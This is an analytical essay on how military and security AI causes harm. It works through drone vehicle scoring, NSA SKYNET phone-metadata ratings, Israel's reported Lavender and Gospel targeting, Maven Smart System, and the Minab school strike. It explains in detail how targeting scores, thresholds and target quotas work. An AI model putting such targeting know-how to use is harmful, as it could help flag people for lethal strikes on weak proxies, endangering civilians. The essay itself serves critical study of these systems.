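# How objectives, constraints, training data and delegated authority cause harm in military and security AI

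## The four inputs that shape what a military or security AI does

Military and security AI is software that armed forces, intelligence services and police use to find, sort, predict or act on things such as vehicles in drone footage, voices on an intercepted radio channel, faces at a checkpoint and incoming missiles. Much of it is decision-support software, which recommends, ranks or drafts while a human formally decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

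The people who build and field a military or security AI system must choose four inputs: the objective function (what it should maximise or find), the constraints (what it may not do), the training data (which examples it learns from) and the delegated authority (what may follow from its output without anyone making a new decision). Each can lead to harm on its own, even in a very simple tool.

### One tool, four inputs

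Imagine a surveillance drone filming a road. Software scores each vehicle by how likely it is to be an armed pickup truck and draws a coloured box around the likely ones for an analyst to look at.

The objective function is the quantity a system is built or trained to maximise or minimise. Suppose the developers give the tool *b* points for marking an armed truck, deduct *c* points for marking a harmless one, and give it nothing for leaving a vehicle unmarked. If the tool puts the probability that a vehicle is armed at *p*, marking it earns *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). That fraction is the threshold, the probability above which the tool marks a vehicle. When *b* equals *c*, the threshold is 0.5, so the tool marks a truck it rates at 0.7. If the developers make the penalty for a false positive (a harmless vehicle wrongly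 marked) nine times the reward for a correct mark, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the tool leaves the same truck unmarked. If there is no penalty for false positives, as is in effect the case when a unit counts only the armed trucks found, the threshold falls to zero and the tool earns the most points on average by marking every vehicle that has any chance of being armed.

The objective also differs from the goal, which is the human purpose behind it. Here the goal might be to protect a convoy from ambush. "Armed pickup" is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. It is imperfect because friendly militias also drive armed pickups, and an ambush party can arrive in a family car.

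A constraint limits what the system may do. For example, the developers might forbid the tool to mark anything within 300 metres of a hospital. The tool can never break this rule if it is a hard constraint, but breaking a soft constraint only lowers its score, so it will still mark a truck near the hospital if its confidence is high enough. Without the rule, the vehicles outside the hospital appear on the analyst's screen, even if the objective and the footage stay the same. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) lists limits for autonomous weapons on the types of target, the duration of the operation and the area of deployment. US policy already contains limits of this sort. Writing to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) summarised the policy as requiring that such weapons work as intended, stay within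 a geographical area and allow termination.

Training data are the labelled or recorded examples from which the system learns. Suppose the developers used desert footage in which trucks with men standing in the back were nearly always armed. The same outline over farmland at harvest time means labourers on their way to work. The tool might give such a truck an estimate of 0.95, when it would have given 0.2 had it learned from farmland footage. Even the strict threshold of 0.9 will not catch the error, because the system only compares the estimate with the threshold and does not check whether the estimate is right. A live database that the tool consults, such as a list of hospitals, is separate from the training data, so someone can correct an outdated list without retraining the tool.

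*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. That is about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, or 3.7 hours at 60. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a weapon likely to kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. Running time is a crude measure, since well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than neighbouring film frames do, and they grant that the developers probably chose with care. Knowing which vehicles, seasons and decoys the frames cover would tell us more. They also point out that a catastrophic failure often destroys an aircraft's records along with the aircraft, which leaves maintenance software with the least data on the most serious failures.

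Delegated authority, finally, is the set of actions a system may take, or cause others to take, without a fresh human decision. The drone tool is only allowed to draw boxes. With more authority, the same score of 0.7 could lead it to swing the camera to follow a truck, add the truck to a target list, point a gun at it, or fire. Blanchard and Bruun cite the US Patriot missile system as a real example. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) adds that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

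Authority and constraints are easy to confuse, but they are separate in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating program splits a commander's request into subtasks and assigns them to specialised agents. Each agent can reach only certain tools and data, which is a constraint. A human must then approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, which limits the system's authority. Even with this formal approval step, the system may still have a good deal of influence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, borrows from economics the distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. Software that produces the list of options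 can gain real authority while managers keep the right to approve the decision.

### The general form

Put together, the four inputs give a rule that covers the drone tool and, roughly, the other systems as well. Let *s* be the situation as the sensors report it, *D* the training data, *C*(*s*) the actions that the hard constraints allow in that situation, and *V* the value that the system estimates for an action *a*, having learned from *D*:

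best action = arg max *V*(*a*, *s*; *D*), over all *a* in *C*(*s*)

The system chooses the permitted action with the highest estimated value. It carries out that action only if the action belongs to *A*, the set of actions it has authority to take; otherwise it passes the choice to a person. Soft constraints are included in *V* as penalties.

The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a "standard model" of the field in which agents do the right thing and the objective defines what the right thing is. Wood and colleagues quote this description but reject the phrase "the right thing" for discussions of ethics and law. Their objection is reasonable, since an agent can do the right thing in this sense and still commit a crime.

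Not every system computes this formula in the field. Developers apply the objective to a large language model during training, so when the model drafts a plan, it relies on learned behaviour rather than searching a list of actions for the highest score. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI (Blanchard and Bruun mention that landmines are sometimes counted as autonomous weapons), and for those *D* is empty. The formula is useful mainly for locating a fault. When a system marks the wrong truck, one can ask whether *V* rewarded the wrong thing, *D* led the system to learn the wrong thing, *C* permitted too much, or *A* allowed the system to attack on a poor guess.

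### From detection to strike

Several steps lie between marking a truck with a box on a screen and destroying it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) lists six steps for targets that turn up too late to be included in the day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain.

Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Commanders set priorities and areas of interest before any sensor switches on, so an objective already shapes the search, and the Air Force tells commanders not to request unfocused detection. Fixing means positively identifying the object and locating it precisely enough to attack. Tracking means keeping it in view. If the sensors lose it, the crew goes back to fixing or even to finding.

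Most constraints enter at the target step. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, estimate collateral damage, check the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fight), and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps, but staff can shorten it by working on it in parallel with the others. The engage step consists of confirming that the target is hostile and sending the order to the weapon's operator. Assessment compares the result with what the commander wanted and may lead to another strike. Its records may also become training data. If they list a dead farmer as a fighter, the next version of the software will learn to look for farmers.

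Delegation along this chain is much older than machine learning. A joint force commander can hand the authority to engage urgent targets to the air component commander, who can pass it down to the chief of combat operations. Aircrews may also receive it, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. Authority over certain sensitive targets stays above the joint force commander. The Air Force acknowledges that with less planning time, crews may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, which raises the risk of collateral damage.

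Blanchard and Bruun place both kinds of system in a wider four-phase cycle: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing it. Decision support can serve in all four phases, though they consider meaningful help with setting goals more an aspiration than a reality. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they identify, select and engage targets. The drone tool helps an analyst find and fix trucks. An autonomous weapon searching for the same trucks would carry out every step from find to engage by itself, so people would have to make the target step's checks before launch. They would be checking a type of vehicle and a stretch of road instead of a particular truck.

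A false positive therefore causes harm differently in the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon attacks the wrong truck unless something stops it, while with decision support a person must first believe the output and then act on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, can reduce the operator to passive approval, so that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, even proposes that the whole kill chain count as a weapon system in its own right.

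Whatever comes of the treaty talks on autonomous weapons, states agree that existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already binds the use of both kinds of system. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, never at other civilians or civilian objects.
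- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that keep civilian harm low, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

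Distinction looks the most like a sorting task that software could learn, although a person's status can depend on what they are doing at that moment. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so any number engineers use to define "excessive" harm reflects somebody's judgement. The duty to call off an attack is hard to fulfil with a weapon that nobody can recall.

### Different systems fail differently

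Wood and colleagues survey military uses of AI from targeting to email and conclude that people should, as far as possible, stop arguing about "AI" as if it were one thing. Their examples support this, since the risks differ from system to system. The obvious dangers of facial recognition, such as the system Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, are bias and false matches. Software that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio traffic raises little concern about bias based on appearance, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. The main concern with "last mile" autonomy, which lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot, is reliability. A swarm adds the question of what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the others. A language model that summarises regulations may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that means something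 else in law.

In most of these cases the trouble starts with the training data or with conditions the data did not cover. How much harm the error then does depends on authority, and classifying systems by type is less helpful for judging that. Flipping a switch, for example, moves the Patriot from one class to another. Wood and colleagues largely set aside the context of use, though they grant that it usually matters more than the system itself for whether a use is permissible. They also note that software for processing intelligence and software for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistake, and that one mistake is more serious only because of what the output is for. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, accounts for this by classifying military AI by whether it is directly involved in lethal force and how much decision-making authority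 it takes over from people.

### Three routes to harm

Harm can result from a wrongful goal. Suppose a government uses the drone tool to find vehicles carrying members of a persecuted minority to worship, so that police can arrest the passengers. Better footage and fewer errors would only make the persecution more efficient.

A defensible goal can also cause harm when developers reward a tool for a poor proxy. The convoy's commander wants to avoid ambushes, but the developers reward the tool for marking vehicles that resemble ones fighters have used. A tool that scores perfectly on this objective will mark the vehicle of every farmer who owns the same model. The developers need to change what they reward, because more examples of the same kind would reinforce the error.

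Sometimes the objective is sound, but the data, the constraints or the authority fail. The training footage may come from another country, someone may leave a clinic off the no-strike list, or a software update may let a tool aim a gun when it previously only drew boxes on a screen. The people in charge can then fix the fault without changing the objective. Some accidents have causes outside the four inputs. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

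One way to tell the routes apart is to imagine the system working exactly as specified, on perfect data and within its limits. If the harm disappears, the data, constraints or authority were at fault. If the harm remains and would dismay the people in charge, the proxy is probably at fault. If it would please them, the goal is wrongful. The test is rough because people choose the limits too. When a commander decides to raise the number of civilian deaths acceptable in a strike, software that stays within the new limit is still working as specified.

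All of these problems can occur in a single case. A unit may pursue a lawful aim using a weak proxy, stale data and limits that its commanders have loosened, and correcting any one of these might have saved the people it killed. Motives can also change. An officer who learns that the proxy selects farmers, and keeps it because it produces more targets, can no longer call the result a specification error.

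## How targeting systems score people and buildings

Software can score people much as the drone tool scored trucks, using phone records instead of video. The most detailed inside account of such scoring is The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides from June 2012. In the slides, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) explain how they looked for al-Qaeda couriers among some 55 million phones in Pakistan. The best-known use in war is by Israel in Gaza. Much of what the public knows about it comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israeli army disputes central parts of their account.

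### From phone records to a target list

The NSA analysts worked with metadata, which show when and where a phone was used and which phones it contacted, but not what anyone said. They started with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers. They then searched for strangers who used their phones in a similar way, rather than tracing calls outward from the seven.

To do this, they condensed each phone's history into 80 numbers, called features. One feature counted the different cell towers a phone had used, because the couriers travelled more than most people. A companion deck on behaviour analytics, also titled *SKYNET* and published by The Intercept, lists other behaviours of interest: taking only incoming calls, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, travelling on particular days of the week, and sharing contacts or routes with other people under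 study. A minibus driver who keeps several SIM cards to save money and mostly answers calls from customers would match several of these.

The analysts then needed to turn 80 features into one score. In the simplest version, they averaged the couriers' features into a typical profile and scored every other phone by how close it came. At a setting that caught half of the known couriers, this method also flagged 20% of ordinary phones. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, worked better. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data and sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has used more than a certain number of towers. The score is typically the share of trees that classify the phone as a courier's.

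Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. If an operator lowers the threshold from 80 points to 70, the list grows, even though nobody has learned anything new about the people added.

### Resemblance and legal status

The random forest's objective was to tell known couriers apart from randomly chosen Pakistanis, so a high score means that a phone is used much as the known couriers used theirs. Whether the law permits an attack on the phone's owner depends instead on whether that person is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that membership of a suspect network does not settle this, and warns that relying on metadata could in practice replace a test of conduct with a test of association.

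In one of the NSA's own results, the highest score among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore went to one that the analysts thought belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime Islamabad bureau chief. The US government had labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and put him on a watch list, according to a report by The Intercept that Privacy SOS quotes. Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who covers militants has to go where they live and talk to people who know them, so his phone may well behave like a courier's.

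The score does not determine how much doubt is acceptable. A rating of 80 out of 100 means an 80% probability that someone is a fighter only if someone has checked that four in five people with that rating are fighters. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the version of the US Defense Department's law of war manual that Just Security quoted said that customary law contained no such presumption.

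### How a small error rate produces a long list of mistakes

The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless people whom a system flags, is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of flagged people who belong on the list. A system can have a very low false-positive rate and still produce a list that is mostly wrong if the people it seeks are rare enough.

Take an invented territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, so that the base rate is 3%. A system catches 90% of the fighters, or 27,000. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 48,500 of the 970,000 other adults. The list then has 75,500 names and only 36% of them are right. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 9,700 others and 74% of the names are right. In general, with base rate *r*, share of fighters caught *t* and false-positive rate *f*:

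precision = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Lowering the threshold on a given system usually raises both *t* and *f*. Suppose the territory's army starts with the version that has a 1% false-positive rate and loosens it until it catches 95% of fighters at a false-positive rate of 5%. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 38,800 other people. Its overall precision falls from 74% to 37%, but fewer than 4% of the added names are fighters. An officer deciding whether to lower the threshold would not see that second figure if given only the precision of the whole list.

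Couriers made up far less than 3% of the people the NSA scored. Its random forest had a false-positive rate of 0.18% at the setting that missed half the couriers. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) applied that rate to 55 million phones and calculated that nearly 99,000 people would be wrongly flagged. The analysts later cut the rate to 0.008% by adding training examples, which would still mean 4,400 false alarms. Since the system missed half the couriers, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 of them for even half the people flagged to be couriers.

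The rates themselves are also open to doubt. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that seven known cases were very few, and that the evaluation was worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it had trained on. The procedure described in the slides partly answers the second criticism. The analysts held out each known courier in turn, trained the model on the rest, and checked whether it could find the missing one. But the slides do not explain whether the 100,000 random phones used in training also supplied the false-alarm rate. If they did, the real false-alarm rate was probably higher.

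Ball's point about numbers is harder to answer. Even if the seven were a random sample of couriers, a threshold that caught four of them might catch anywhere from about 18% to 90% of all couriers. In a test on 100,000 phones, a false-alarm rate of 0.008% means eight false alarms. The extra training examples also came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, which would make the model score travellers even higher.

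As further evidence, the analysts noted that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. They would have expected only 0.64 by chance. But an earlier analyst may have picked those phones for the same travel habits, and the overlap is weak evidence about the other 479.

None of this shows that SKYNET killed anyone. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, which brought the statistical criticism to a wide audience, linked the programme to a former NSA and CIA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata." But inferring thousands of deaths from 99,000 false alarms requires assuming that officials applied that threshold to the whole population and treated the result as a strike list. The slides describe neither step. Just Security thought it more likely that analysts and commanders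 weighed such analysis alongside other sources.

### Lavender

In Gaza, by contrast, journalists have described ratings that led to strikes. The main source is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli magazine +972 published that April with its sister publication Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 told the reporters about a system called Lavender. They said it processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

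A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests what such ratings may be based on. It does not name Lavender, but it lists signs that could raise a person's score, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Civilians also change phones and addresses often in wartime.

According to the officers, a change of policy created the demand for the system. In earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff had first built a file on each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, and staff could not build tens of thousands of files by hand. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer the article calls B., said this was the peak and that the number kept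 changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

The officers also said that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. This figure is the share of errors among people Lavender had already marked, not a false-positive rate. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the reasons for each name. If 10% of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people, equivalent to a false-positive rate of about 0.16% across Gaza's population.

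A sample of 300 names is large enough that chance alone would move the result by only three or four percentage points. The more serious problem is what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants, so somebody can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. One officer asked whether to count a person who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who used to belong and has left. The result also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. If the army later lowered the threshold, the names this added were probably wrong more often.

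The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants. But +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If the list contained all 30,000 and no other militants, 81% of it would be right. Islamic Jihad militants may account for the difference, and all three numbers are rough.

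The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the reporters that no such kill list existed, that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. The Washington Times (2024) reported that, on the day of publication, the army also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about operatives. Four days after publication, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information on suspected targets, according to UPI (2024).

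Both sides agree that Lavender exists and contains intelligence on suspected militants. They disagree about whether it rates people and how much an analyst does before a strike. An officer who spoke under his own title gave some support to the officers' account of the rating. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a machine that learned from known militants, ranked other people by their similarity to them, and applied a threshold. He added that people made the final decisions. He said the army first used the machine in May 2021, so it may have been a predecessor of Lavender.

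The only evidence for the 37,000 names, the sample check and the changing thresholds is the anonymous testimony. Fortune (2024) and other outlets repeated it within a day or so but added no evidence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. The officers' accounts also differ. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, whereas others said that approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war and that the lists were used most widely some weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

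### Where's Daddy and the Gospel

A rating does not include a person's location, so the army used several tracking programs to find people, according to the officers. One, called Where's Daddy?, followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family home. An officer could then mark the house for bombing. The officers said a home was the easiest place to find a person because surveillance systems could automatically link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house.

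It is dangerous to optimise for how easily someone can be found, because when a man's phone settles at his home in the evening, his wife and children are likely to be there too. Whether the strike could go ahead then depended on the civilian casualty allowance. The army replied that it assesses the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each target individually.

Errors also accumulate from one stage to the next. Suppose, in a hypothetical system, that the judgment that a person is a fighter, the assumption that he has the phone attributed to him, and the location are each right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 73% of alerts lead to a house with a fighter in it. The 90% check of Lavender covered only affiliation. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined Lavender, Where's Daddy?, the Gospel and a tool for monitoring evacuations through phone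 data, and concluded that all four rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings as targets. On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesperson said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" while improving the quality of intelligence. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence told +972 Magazine for its 2023 investigation that it recommended, among other things, the private homes of suspected militants. They described recommendations but no numerical rating, so outsiders do not know how the Gospel weighs the evidence on a building or whether it has an adjustable threshold.

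Under the law, a building is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Association with a person or an organisation is a much weaker test. One former intelligence official said that "there is no building that does not have something of Hamas in it", and that anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could therefore do so. Another, who had taken part in earlier offensives, recalled orders to look for towers where half a floor could be linked to Hamas.

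The army counted 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war as "power targets", a class that includes residential towers and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the real purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If that is right, the goal itself was wrongful. The army says it attacks military targets, not civilians. The investigation does not show how many of the 1,329 targets came from the Gospel.

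### When the number of targets becomes the objective

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, praised the military's new AI-based system in an interview. He said the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 in a day in 2021. A source who had worked in the army's target production unit described the effect on staff: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

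A quota of this kind sets the threshold by the number of names required, whereas the threshold in the drone example came from weighing the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of a correct mark. A unit that must deliver 100 names a day goes down the ranking until it has 100, so the threshold is the hundredth person's score. As the unit uses up the highest-scoring names, the threshold falls, even if nobody has decided that weaker evidence is now acceptable.

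B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors were shouting for more. When the definition of a Hamas operative widened, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Each of these accounts comes from one person, and the army denies the practice they describe. Even if they are wrong, any unit whose superiors count its targets has a reason to lower the threshold.

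The pace of the war added to the pressure. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. According to intelligence sources, 100 to 200 attacks a day had left the air force without targets of military value within three weeks in 2014 and within ten days in 2021. Better software can find real targets that analysts would have missed, and in 2023 the army had also widened its definition of a target. A lower threshold would also increase the number of targets, so the count alone cannot show whether standards fell.

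### When such tools would make targeting more precise

Defenders of these systems say they make attacks more accurate. An Israeli intelligence official said the Gospel allowed precision strikes that did great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants". B., though critical of much else, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Both views have some basis, because people also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or angry.

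Whether the defence holds depends on the numbers. For nine names in ten to be right, a system may flag at most one harmless person for every nine fighters. In the invented territory that means 3,000 mistakes among 970,000 people, a false-positive rate of 0.31%. If only 1% of the adults were fighters, the rate would have to be 0.10%. The defence is much easier to sustain when analysts use the tool on a group they already have good reason to suspect, or when a separate source confirms the result:

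| Invented search, catching 90% of fighters at each step | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 adults, 5% false-positive rate | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| 1,000,000 adults, 1% false-positive rate | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 adults, 5% rate, then an independent source with the same accuracy | 24,300 | 2,425 | 91% |
| 1,000 men seen near a rocket launch site, 300 of them fighters, 5% rate | 270 | 35 | 89% |

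The last two rows are optimistic. A farmer who lives next to the launch site probably resembles a fighter more than a random adult does, so the false-positive rate would be higher in that group. The NSA analysts ran into this problem when their first detector performed much worse on phones that had stayed in the Afghanistan–Pakistan region than it had in their initial experiments. An analyst who checks a name against the same phone records is not an independent source either.

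Precision in Gaza therefore depends heavily on the human checks, which are disputed. If analysts examined each target against separate evidence, as the army says, even a mediocre rating could have led to an accurate list. The officers said the only check was whether the target was a man. If all the fighters are men and half of the people flagged by mistake are women, that check would raise the precision of the list in the table's first row from 36% to 53%.

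The defence also depends on what the rating is compared with. Nearly any rating is better than shelling a neighbourhood with no information about who is in it, but a rating has to be very good to match a file that officers compile by hand on a single commander. The army's spokesman Daniel Hagari said on 9 October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", which suggests that precision was not what commanders wanted most at the time. A more accurate method can still kill more people by mistake if the army uses it more often. An army that attacks 50 people a year and is wrong about one in five makes 10 mistakes, while one that attacks 37,000 and is wrong about one in ten makes 3,700.

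## What targeting systems learn and read, and what follows when it is wrong

A targeting system can do every calculation correctly and still select a school as a target if the information it works from is wrong. Its developers may have trained it on footage from a different kind of place, or the people who labelled the footage may have made mistakes. A well-trained system may also rely on a record that is years out of date. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry blame such a record, among other failures, for the US strike that killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

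### Unrepresentative data, wrong labels and stale records

Training data are unrepresentative when they differ from the conditions the system has to work in. Suppose the drone tool that marks armed pickups is right about 95% of vehicles in the desert and 40% of vehicles in snow. If 98% of the test footage shows desert, the developers will measure an accuracy of about 94%. A unit that takes the tool north, where 80% of the vehicles it films stand on snow, will get an accuracy of 51%, even though the code contains no errors.

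The proportion of armed vehicles in the footage matters as much as the scenery. Developers often collect similar numbers of armed and harmless vehicles, because a tool learns slowly from footage in which almost nothing is armed. When half the vehicles are armed, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a vehicle is armed. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is armed, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or one to eleven, a probability of about 8%. Unless somebody corrects the score for this difference, the analyst still sees 0.9.

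Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a model learns to predict the label and has no access to the fact behind it. If a share *p* of the trucks with a certain look are really armed, and the labellers mistake a share *e* of the harmless ones for armed, a tool that learns perfectly will arrive at

learned estimate = *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*

If one truck in five is armed and half of the harmless ones are mislabelled as armed, the tool estimates a 0.6 probability that a truck is armed, so at a threshold of 0.5 it marks every truck. Testing will not expose this error if the same people labelled the test footage, because the tool scores well by repeating their mistakes. Adding footage with the same labelling errors will not help either.

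A stale record causes harm after training. In the general rule given earlier, the data *D* may be faultless while *s*, the situation as reported to the system, is out of date. The system then draws the right conclusion from a description that is no longer true. If the list of protected sites is stale too, the constraint *C*(*s*) also fails. Even slow change adds up. If 1% of the sites on a list change their use each year, about 7% will have changed after seven years, or 68 sites on a list of 1,000. A more accurate missile doesn't help, because it will still hit the location given in the record.

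The remedies also differ. Developers have to gather new footage to cover new conditions, and relabel the data and retrain the model to correct wrong labels. A stale record only needs a corrected entry, but someone has to know about the change.

### What the Maven Smart System reads and does

Maven shows live sensor data, old records and machine-written text on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The data can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange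 data.

Computer-vision models search the live video and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target, and a person then accepts or rejects the label. After the user selects a target, an algorithm recommends and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Maven can also suggest possible targets and help staff rank them, according to Albergotti (2026) in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

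Palantir later connected language models to Maven through its own AI platform, and so far the model has been Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question it in ordinary language, upload documents and ask for possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief said that such models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. It is unclear how much they did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes language models that scan and summarise documents and are far from being able to make targeting decisions. CSIS credits the whole platform with helping the US to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but does not specify how much the language model contributed.

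Most published figures about Maven concern speed. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. An anonymous official said computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models had increased it a further fivefold. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no measure of how often Maven's identifications are right.

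The accuracy figures people usually cite for Maven are older ones, which Bloomberg reported in February 2024. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. The models have changed since then, and CSIS reports that by all accounts Maven performs much better now, but it gives no newer figure for comparison. One would expect accuracy to drop this sharply in snow if the training data included little of it, although snow also makes tanks harder for anyone to see.

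Even if the figures still held, they would show only how many tanks Maven finds. They do not include a false-positive rate, so nobody can use them to work out what share of the yellow boxes are right. Human review also catches false detections more easily than missed ones. An analyst can reject a box drawn around a bus, but will notice a tank with no box only by watching the rest of the video, which is the work Maven was meant to save.

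### The school in Minab

This has little bearing on Minab, because the compound there had been in a database for years and did not have to be detected. Albergotti notes that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the country's most powerful military force. US intelligence had listed the site as one of the Guards' naval facilities. The fullest account of the school's destruction is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Its main sources are unnamed officials directly involved in the inquiry. Commercial satellite images show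 that by about 2017 walls divided the school from the base and it had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

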